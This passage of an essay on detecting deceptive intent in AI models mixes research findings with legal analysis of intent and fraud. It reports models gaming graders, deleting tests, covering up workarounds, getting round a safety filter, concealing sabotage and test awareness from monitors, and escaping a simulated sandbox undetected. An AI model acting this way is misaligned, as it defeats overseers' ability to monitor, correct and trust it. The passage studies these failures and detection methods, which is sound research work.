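| Deleting the test | "removing a file is different" from modifying one; the file was redundant | "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'" |

The quotations in the last column come from the verbaliser, and features support some of them. Features for strategic manipulation were active while Mythos Preview was removing traces of its workaround. In the database case, no worrying features were active when the model wrote its search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active only once the answer appeared.

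The text and the activations differ less in some of these cases than in others. The model wrote down much of its plan when it wrote that the error range should look "tight but not implausibly tight", and anyone who read that would have had good reason to be suspicious. The person who set the task would have learned nothing about the plan from the answer alone. This case is closer to the silent poker player than to Dana. The file comparisons are more like Dana's remark that the wardrobe suits the room. Anthropic accepts that the model's reason was technically plausible, and an honest programmer might have left the same comment.

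The main doubt is whether the signals reflect the model's own aim or only the kind of thing it was doing. In another session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from putting a risky setting in a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then tried to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, although the model had written nothing about either. But the verbaliser's output suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Similarly, the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" might describe what code like this is usually for.

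The tools also gave conflicting results for the deleted test. The verbaliser's output mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no active feature for grading. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser in this case and suspects that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. However, the model had been told that most of its reward depended on making the tests pass. The verbaliser may have repeatedly picked up that statement without it influencing the model's decision to delete the file.

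Steering experiments could help show whether these internal states guided the model's conduct, as a deceptive intention would have to. But Anthropic reports no such experiments on the two cover-ups and says it did not test whether the signals about a grader affected what the model did. The evidence that the states were present is therefore stronger than the evidence that they guided its conduct. Both cover-ups come from earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes such episodes as rare and has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

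### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Anthropic has better figures on how often the model suspects a test without writing that it does. In its automated audits, an AI investigator puts the model into invented situations that might lead it to misbehave. The researchers left out situations that mentioned testing or monitoring, and applied the verbaliser to the activations at the start of each of the model's turns. They found no sign that Mythos Preview suspected a test in 83.0% of turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous. They found signs of suspicion in the other 7.6%, and in most of those turns the model did not mention it.

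For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from sessions in which Anthropic's staff used the model for programming. Seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed suspicion of being tested. This suggests that the verbaliser does not report suspicion indiscriminately, although programming sessions differ from audits in many other ways. Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in real conversations where more is at stake.

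In one audit, the model acted as an assistant for a fictional credit union. A user wanted to add a beneficiary to their accounts and made remarks that hinted at suicidal thoughts. In its reasoning, the model treated the user as a person who might be in distress, and it gently offered crisis line details. But the verbaliser's output included the phrase "This is an AI safety test scenario". Leaving this suspicion out of the written reasoning was hardly deception, because nobody had asked the model whether it thought the user was real, and offering help would have been right even if the user was not.

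A probe for the same suspicion gave noisy results that were only weakly consistent with the verbaliser's. The exact figure of 7.6% is therefore less certain than the large difference between audits and ordinary use.

To see whether the suspicion affects behaviour, the researchers steered an early version of the model by subtracting patterns for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted help with something harmful. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with these patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models normally did.

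Recognising a test therefore seems to make the model behave slightly better. But subtracting these patterns would weaken the model's suspicions whether or not it writes them down, so the experiment can't show how much the unwritten ones matter.

Newer models show more of this awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, reports significant rates of awareness of being tested or graded, which the model does not always put into words. It also reports that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), the model showed a hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high. It almost never mentioned this awareness, which changed how it presented its work but not the code itself.

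For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic counted an audit only if the activations seemed to connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audits met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. These percentages can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because one audit contains many turns. As cheema also objects, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. An AI judge decided whether the activations connected awareness to a choice, and only an experiment could show that the model would have chosen differently without that awareness.

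One of the main ways outside evaluators can detect such awareness is by reading a model's chain of thought, if the developer lets them see it. Apollo Research (2026) expects this to become less reliable, because more capable models should be better at concealing what they have noticed.

### How often written reasoning omits what influenced an answer

Researchers can also show that a model has left something out of its written reasoning without examining its activations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.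 Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the models were not just being brief.

In another experiment, researchers trained models in settings with a flaw that rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

An unmentioned hint may have influenced the model without the model trying to act on it, just as the position of the stockings influenced shoppers. The omission therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a hidden aim. Exploiting a flaw looks more purposeful because the model gains by it, but training could also have produced a habit of choosing the rewarded answer.

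Later studies have measured other kinds of omission, so they do not show whether the 2025 figures have improved. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of cybersecurity skills and then asked the models about their behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases and rarely flagged it in their reasoning. They often acknowledged an action but described it as permitted. A model that does this has reported its action and may disagree with AISI only about the rules. AISI adds that its automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

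In a different study, AISI examined whether models would continue sabotage already begun earlier in a task. When the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning conflicted with what it presented to users in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI is uncertain why. In these cases, the sabotage was visible in the chain of thought but concealed in the output, so a monitor with access to the reasoning could have caught the model.

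A third pattern appeared after an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the AISI test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

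When asked, Mythos 5 could state a fact that it had left out, or even contradicted, when it acted. It may have known the truth all along and written a convenient excuse. Or the direct question may have made it consider something it would otherwise have overlooked, much as a remark about explosives seems to have changed how GPT-4 understood a French text. In that case, the excuse would be careless rather than insincere. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the model represented its targets as real before anyone asked.

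### Keeping an aim out of the text

Omitting an aim from written reasoning is more worrying if the model can still pursue it. Anthropic tests this by giving a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and instructing it to complete both without alerting a monitor. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. With plenty of room to reason, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in nearly every attempt, which the monitor noticed. Mythos Preview wrote about the main task without naming the side task.

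The low success rate shows that this was still difficult in April. The model was also worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a secret password through a long series of questions, so it was not better at every kind of concealment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested, both at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company found no long-running strategic deception when it monitored the model's use inside the company, although monitors that depend on text could miss an aim that a model kept out of its writing.

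AISI's tests also suggest that models are getting harder to monitor. The monitor is typically a leading AI model that reviews another model's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a model are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report of their figures, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

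Monitoring only a model's actions does not fully make up for this. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes trials in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all trials even though the researchers had turned off its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

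凤凰网 notes that the models in the tests of controlled reasoning were following explicit instructions to leave something out, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. Obeying such an instruction shows that a model can keep a known aim out of its text, but not that it has aims of its own that it could not state if asked.

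## How deceptive intent could be shown without a report

When a model writes nothing about an aim to mislead, investigators need other evidence of it. An active concept of concealment isn't enough, because the model may only be recognising what its own code will do. That possibility remains open for Mythos Preview's cover-ups. To have an aim to conceal, a model must believe the truth it is concealing and have someone's false belief as a goal, and that goal must shape what it does.

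### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in November 2025 that researchers cannot yet show that any deception detector works. To test one, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and many examples in use have other explanations.

Some apparent deception is only a reflex. Predators mistake a stick insect for a twig, but the insect has no plan to fool them. A model that has learned to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears may have no such plan either. It may not even believe that the answer is wrong, because training could have taught it that the phrase changes which answer is right.

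Role-play is harder to rule out. MASK, a test of honesty, puts models in situations where they have a reason to lie. In one, the model plays an official at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe after a suspected breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and then assured him that they were. MASK would label this dishonest. But the stage directions suggest that the model took the prompt as a request for fiction, and writing a fictional character who lies doesn't deceive the reader.

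A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and his co-authors told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and Gemini then said it was Qwen. Only long questioning and strong evidence brought back its usual identity. When they instead asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the remark "You can stop roleplaying now" was enough. They conclude that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

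They also consider several ways round these problems. One is to leave intent aside and look for known falsehoods, statements that the model itself believes to be false. Models say such things more readily than they deceive strategically, so examples are easier to collect. Follow-up questions could also turn subtler deception into plain lies. A detector of falsehoods would miss Mary's true answer about her ex, but it might catch her answer to "Did you see your ex last night?" The approach still depends on knowing what the model believes, so reflexes, roles and changed beliefs cause the same trouble.

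Researchers could instead train a belief into a model, for example with documents about an invented world, and then train the model to lie about it. But they would still have to check that the belief had taken hold, which is harder once the model has learned to deny it. Agents doing real work offer better evidence in one respect, because their actions can contradict their words, just as Dana's furniture contradicts what she says. But their behavior also has more possible explanations, such as a habit that training happened to reward.

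Detectors that learn from simple lies might also catch strategic ones. Smith and his co-authors don't rule this out, but nobody could demonstrate it without clear examples of strategic deception. One test they suggest for future work needs no labels. Two equally good players play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has a lie detector. If that player wins more often, the detector is picking up something useful, although that may only be which player has the role that calls for lying.

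### Labels taken from written reasoning

Another workaround is to label responses using the model's own reasoning. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, did this for o1-preview. OpenAI flagged 0.8% of the model's responses as deceptive and classed 0.38% as apparently intentional, because the reasoning contained some evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong. These were mainly cases where a user asked for references and the model, unable to look them up, made up plausible ones.

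Knowing that an answer is wrong satisfies the belief condition for deception, but it doesn't quite establish an aim to deceive. A model that invents a reference may be trying to convince the user that the reference exists, or only trying to produce something in the right format. The count also leaves out every case in which the written reasoning gave no sign of deception. Smith and his co-authors point out that if researchers label all of those cases honest, they can't tell whether a detector is picking up deception or only talk about deception. A fall in the count from one model to the next would also be ambiguous, since the newer model might deceive less or might write down less of its reasoning.

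More recent studies mostly label beliefs and leave intentions aside. One example is Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and dishonest answers. As *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes it, one part counts an answer as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it then gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. In another part, a user states a harmful purpose, and the model's answer counts as a lie if it differs from its usual one. Smith and his co-authors gave Gemma 3 27B a similar question from a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal", so it was probably not trying to fool the user.

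In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues asked models a question neutrally and then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, another AI model, instructed not to infer intent, judged whether the later one was a lie. This check changed about a quarter of the labels.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also use written reasoning, but as evidence of belief. They trained models at AISI to hold a secret and deny it. One model believed its user was a woman. It used the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when the user asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is good evidence because it reveals the belief without anyone asking about it. The researchers then kept only the denials in which the model's reasoning clearly showed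 the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular. Proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that someone can detect.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) targets known falsehoods because "deception" usually implies intent. A statement can be labeled a known falsehood if it contradicts a fact given earlier in the conversation, what the model says once the pressure is removed, or what its training must have taught it. These labels can cover a lie that the model's reasoning never mentions. They miss cases where a model misleads with true statements or silence, and they don't show the purpose of a false statement.

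### One variable or the organisation of the whole

An intention would be easiest to find if it corresponded to one internal variable. Some states seem to work this way. For example, researchers have found a direction in models' activations that reliably triggers refusals, so they can measure that direction instead of saying that the model "has decided to refuse." Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith suspect that strategic deception may not work like this (*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, 2025).

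A model might build an intention to deceive out of several simpler states, or represent it in several overlapping ways. Or the intention might exist only in how the whole system is organised. A chess program that searches through possible moves can know that one move is better than another, but that knowledge lies in the search as a whole rather than in any single variable. Angelou and Smith compare someone looking for the variable to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who has seen every part of the campus and still wants to see the university.

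A reader commented that this was too pessimistic. Interpretability tools can sometimes detect that a model's output contradicts its beliefs, and researchers can make progress on particular intentions without a general theory of them. Even if an intention had no compact description, some part of the network would implement it, and narrowing that part down to half the network would be useful. One author replied that they did not disagree much, and that the essay was meant to challenge the assumption that a convenient variable will *always* exist. The author also conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples might not require settling the question, although the labels would normally come from behaviour.

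If researchers find a state that carries an aim and can change the model's conduct by changing that state, they have all the correspondence they need for that case. The dispute matters most when they find no such state, because the aim may be absent or may be spread across many states. A neurologist who found no "hide the damp" signal in Dana's brain would not have shown that she didn't intend to hide it, since Bratman's theory doesn't require a single state to play the role of an intention.

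### How well detectors work

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe, which scores a weighted sum of a model's activations, on simple factual statements. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, inserted the same statements as its response in both cases, and trained the probe to distinguish the two instructions. They left out the last five tokens, so the training data included "The blue whale is the…" but not the ending that would make the sentence true or false.

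The probe transferred well to scenarios such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the alarm threshold, and correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on a small model, Gemma 2 9B, where it scored only 0.374 on MASK questions about well-known facts. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The researchers conclude that these probes detect deceptive intent, and that intent takes different forms. But the training examples differed only in which character the model had to play, so the probe may have learned to recognise a role. That would explain why such probes often wrongly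 flag fiction as deceptive.

Training a model with rewards can also make a probe unreliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which the average probe score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after such training, even though the training did not reward the models for evading the probe. In the paper's own experiments, truth probes trained only on compliant answers scored near zero on deceptive ones, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000. A score near zero means that a probe ranks nearly everything backwards, so the information was still in the activations.

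Other detectors have had similar difficulty with unfamiliar lies. Liars' Bench found that existing methods performed near chance in many of its settings. In Anthropic's study, Hopkins and colleagues trained models to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without that training.

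Hopkins and colleagues suggest explanations similar to those of Smith and his co-authors. Some of the labelled lies may have been reflexes, and some prompts may have changed the model's beliefs. Alternatively, a model may have no access to why it gave an answer. In one setting, models learned from examples that a star marked the correct option, chose a wrong answer because it was starred, and then justified it without mentioning the star. Such a model may be like the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings. Teaching it to confess would not help if it has no access to what influenced its answer.

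Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers. The three methods that did not read the model's reasoning had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies induced by prompts, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the researchers' secret-keeping models. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

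The best results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. They compared a model that lied when it denied having a hidden goal with one that truthfully denied having the same goal. With the reasoning removed, so that the transcripts had the same structure, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe scored above 0.90 on five of eight models with hidden goals.

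A simpler measure did about as well, with a median score of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. Even when a model denies a goal, the probability it gives to an admission may therefore be measurably raised, which is closer to Gil's masked knowledge than to an aim that the model could never report.

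The probe's results on two of their models depended heavily on context. The first model had learned to do badly at maths and deny it, and the probe scored only 0.63 on its denials. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers think the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal until it saw the evidence, much as the poker novice learned of his bluffing from his coach. The second model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers think the character that free users meet may believe it has no such goal.

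Even a very high AUROC may not be enough for routine monitoring. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases when the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of neutral turns. A correct result from a probe for known falsehoods shows that the model didn't believe what it said, but not why it said it. In Dana's case, the equivalent evidence could show that she believes the wall is damp, but not why she moved the wardrobe.

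### Whether models can recognise what they meant to say

If models could recognise their own intentions, asking them would be more useful. Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote its answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident.

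They repeated the experiment after planting the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, planting the matching concept before the answer significantly reduced how often the model disowned it. Planting the concept after the answer had no similar effect.

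The visible text was the same each time, so the model can't have been judging from the transcript alone. It was also using its earlier activations, which is part of what Anscombe's account would require of a model that knows what it is doing. But its report was wrong, because the researchers had chosen the word and the planted pattern had not produced it. A model's report can depend on its internal state and still describe an intention it never acted on. The model may also have checked only whether "bread" was a word it had been likely to say, which requires much less than recognising a purpose.

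In a separate test, the researchers told the models that a thought might be planted in them and asked whether they noticed one. At best, Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, and it never reported a planted thought in 100 trials without one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can also notice that something is unusual, but often name the wrong concept, favouring common, concrete ones such as "apple". This is a serious limitation for detecting deceit, which depends on the content of the intention.

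Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had planted a concept, even though its activations showed clear signs that it had detected one. These signs weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. This resembles removing a mask, although the hidden knowledge was about a planted concept, not one of the model's own aims.

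### A combined test

Each kind of evidence has a gap that another can fill. Suppose an AI assistant answers buyers' questions for Dana's agency. It has the survey on file, but when buyers ask about the condition of the house, it tells them about the new boiler. The boiler is new, so a detector of falsehoods would not flag the answer, and in its reasoning the assistant writes only that buyers care about heating. An investigator could proceed in four steps.

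1. Establish what the assistant believes. In a copy of the conversation, ask it to estimate the cost of repairs. If it includes treatment for damp, it has not lost track of the survey. Telling it to stop any role-play, and then repeating the buyer's question, helps to show whether it was only playing a salesman.
2. Change what the buyer knows. Tell the assistant that one buyer has read the survey of this house, and that another has read a survey that found damp next door. Both remarks mention damp, so they should remind the assistant of it equally. If it discusses the damp only with the first buyer, a fixed habit of praising boilers can't explain the difference. A third buyer, who will think the house dry whatever he hears, supplies the counterfactual test. Removing the boiler from the file shows whether the assistant finds another distraction.
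3. Intervene on the suspected aim. The state that records whether a buyer knows about the damp is the wrong target, because altering it would only change the assistant's view of the buyer. A better candidate is a state that varies with whether the assistant has anything to gain from a sale. Suppress it and repeat the first two steps. The assistant should now mention the damp, while still believing that it exists and that the buyer doesn't know. Restoring the state should bring the evasion back, and suppressing random patterns of the same strength should do nothing.
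4. Ask the assistant what it was trying to do. The answer shows whether it can report the aim, not whether it has one.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| It talks about the boiler whatever the buyer knows | Habit or reflex |
| It mentions the damp as soon as the role-play ends | Playing a part |
| Its repair estimate leaves out the damp | Ignorance or a changed belief |
| A concealment feature is active, but suppressing it changes nothing | Recognising concealment without aiming at it |
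| It adapts to what buyers know, and suppressing one state stops the evasion but leaves its beliefs intact | An intention to deceive, whether or not it can report it |
| It adapts to what buyers know, but no single state controls this | Probably an intention, spread across the network or not yet located |

The last result would be the hardest to act on. The evidence would then be the same kind as the evidence against Dana, whose brain nobody has examined. Its strength would depend on how many different buyers and distractions the investigator had tried.

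## What the law requires, from purpose to negligence

Courts can infer what people intended from their conduct, without examining their brains. A prosecutor could use the borrowed bookcase and the bare wall on Friday to show that Dana aimed to mislead her buyers, and would not need a confession. But proving that aim might not be enough to convict her. Most serious offences require a particular state of mind, called mens rea, and the usual definitions of it require the defendant to have been aware of something.

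### The four levels of the Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for American legislatures. According to *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014), 34 states have adopted it or drawn heavily on it. Section 2.02 of the Code defines four levels of fault, which apply separately to the defendant's conduct, its results and the surrounding circumstances.

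Suppose a state made it a crime to cause the buyer of a damp house to believe it is dry. The dampness is a circumstance, and the buyer's belief is a result. Dana could commit this crime at any of the four levels, depending on her state of mind.

| Level | What the Code requires about the buyer's false belief | What Dana might be thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is her "conscious object" | "If they see that wall, they won't buy." |
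| Knowledge | She is "aware that it is practically certain" that she will cause it | "The wardrobe only fits here. It's a pity they won't see the damp." |
| Recklessness | She "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it | "That smell could be damp, but I'll put the wardrobe there anyway." |
| Negligence | She "should be aware" of such a risk | Nothing about damp, because she filed the survey without reading it. |

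Only the first Dana wants the buyers to be wrong. She leaves the wall bare for buyers who have read the survey, but that is no defense, because a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose under the Code. The second Dana doesn't want the buyers to be wrong but is sure they will be.

The reckless Dana need only be aware of a risk, which can be substantial even if the harm is unlikely. Ginther and colleagues quote an example from Colorado's Supreme Court, in which someone puts a single bullet in a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The risk must also be unjustifiable. A surgeon who performs a very dangerous operation is not reckless if she reasonably thinks the patient has no safer option.

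Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. The *Model Penal Code* compares the defendant with a reasonable person in her situation, and her failure to notice the risk must be a gross departure from that person's standard of care. But *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) describes crimes of negligence as exceptions. Under the Code, an offence whose definition specifies no level of culpability requires at least recklessness, so awareness of a risk is the normal minimum.

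The Dana who sincerely thinks the house is dry does not reach that minimum. Hiding the damp may be her object, but not her conscious object, and she is not aware of any risk. At most she is negligent, since she read the survey and a careful agent would have remembered it. She is therefore less culpable under the Code than the agent with only one suitable wall, even though that agent does not wish to mislead anyone and Dana adapts her furniture to what each buyer knows.

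Later drafters have kept this requirement. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* defines acting purposely as causing a result that one "consciously desires".

The Code requires less awareness of the action itself. A movement can be voluntary if it comes from the person's effort, "either conscious or habitual", so Suzy acts voluntarily when she locks her door while thinking about something else. But conduct under hypnosis is not voluntary. If cold control theory is right, hypnotised people intend what they do but are unaware of intending it, so the Code excuses them entirely because their intention is unconscious.

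### Direct and oblique intent

Lawyers say a person has direct intent when she aims at a result, and oblique intent when she only foresees it as virtually certain. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, part of a legal textbook, gives the example of a woman who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to kill her husband, but the bomb fails to explode. She directly intended to kill her husband, and if she believed the other passengers would die too, she obliquely intended to kill them. Under the Code, she would then be guilty of attempting to murder all of them, though the older common law is less clear about the passengers.

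The Code uses "intentionally" to mean only "purposely" and classes oblique intent as knowledge. English courts use the word more broadly. Since *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury in a murder case may find that the defendant intended to kill if death was virtually certain and he realised it.

Some philosophers of law think neither "intentionally" nor "unintentionally" fits cases where a person foresees a harm but does not aim at it. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) quotes H. L. A. Hart's discussion of Barrett, who blew up a prison wall in 1867 to free prisoners and killed people living nearby. Hart thought that if Barrett realised they would die, it would be misleading to say he killed them "unintentionally", because the word suggests an accident. He preferred "knowingly". The choice of word seldom affects the verdict, because American criminal law usually treats purpose and knowledge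 alike.

The law has therefore extended guilt from results people aim at to results they merely foresee, but not to results they aim at without being aware of it. The one-wall agent has oblique intent to mislead her buyers, whereas the sincere Dana has neither direct nor oblique intent.

### Fraud and honest belief

The leading English case on fraud is *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus stating that it had the right to use steam power instead of horses. In fact it needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors assumed they would get. The Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares because of the prospectus, sued the directors for deceit.

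The House of Lords decided in the directors' favour because they had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell said that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it is true, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false. He considered the third case an instance of the second, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. Carelessness alone is not fraud. If a belief is very unreasonable, that is evidence that the speaker never held it, but a court convinced that he did must find for him.

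This test is close to the weaker version of Thomas Carson's definition of deception. It would protect Dana when she tells buyers that the house is dry. Moving the wardrobe could also count as a false statement in law. In *Gordon v Selico* (1986), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that covering up dry rot in a flat before a sale amounted to representing that the flat had none. But Dana would again have the defence that she honestly believed the house was dry.

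Parliament responded to *Derry v Peek* in 1890 by making directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them. It did not change the general rule on fraud.

English criminal law later adopted a similar position. The Theft Act 1968 covered any deception by words or conduct, "whether deliberate or reckless". To deceive recklessly, a person had to be aware that what he was representing might be untrue. Silence could be enough, as when a diner who had decided not to pay went on sitting in a restaurant as though he would. A person could also deceive by misrepresenting his own state of mind. In *R v King* (1979), a man selling a car had altered its mileage reading. He truthfully warned that the reading might be wrong, but he was still guilty because he also claimed not to know whether it was correct.

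The Fraud Act 2006 replaced these offences in January 2007. Under its main provision, a person commits fraud if he dishonestly makes a false representation, intending by doing so to make a gain or cause a loss. The prosecution no longer has to prove that anyone believed the representation, but it still has to prove that the defendant knew it was, or might be, untrue or misleading. Dana intends to gain by selling the house but is not aware that her arrangements might mislead anyone.

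American consumer protection law largely removes this obstacle. The Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that could affect their choices, regardless of the seller's intent. On that standard, a wardrobe in front of a damp wall is deceptive whatever Dana believes. State laws vary, and some require knowledge or intent for particular practices. The seller's state of mind can also affect the remedy. For example, to obtain civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, the Commission must show that the seller knew the conduct was deceptive or that the circumstances fairly imply such knowledge.

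This standard suits a regulator whose main concern is to stop buyers from being misled. It does not distinguish a swindler from an honest seller with a badly worded advertisement, which is a good reason not to imprison people on this standard alone.

### Wilful blindness

The law comes closest to dealing with self-deception in its rules on wilful blindness. Suppose the owner of the house tells Dana she would be happier not reading the survey. She thinks it very probably mentions damp, so she leaves the envelope sealed and shows the house. If an offence requires her to know about the damp, she can say she didn't know.

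Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* mostly rules out that excuse. A person counts as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The Dana with the sealed envelope has no such belief, so she counts as knowing. The definition of "knowingly" in the *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* also includes awareness of a high probability, but does not itself contain the exception.

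Federal courts developed a similar doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to patents in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents but didn't tell him it was a copy. SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was leading an American retailer to infringe a patent.

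The U.S. Supreme Court held that wilful blindness is enough if the defendant personally thinks it highly probable that something is true and deliberately acts to avoid finding out. Being aware of a mere risk, or failing to check, does not meet this standard. Rantanen (2011) explains in a commentary on the decision that the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, where defendants cannot escape liability by shielding themselves from clear evidence.

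A summary by the law firm Day Pitney quotes two reasons for the doctrine of wilful blindness. People who deliberately avoid learning facts are as culpable as those who know them, and they "in effect have actual knowledge" of those facts. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, did not accept wilful blindness as proof of knowledge.

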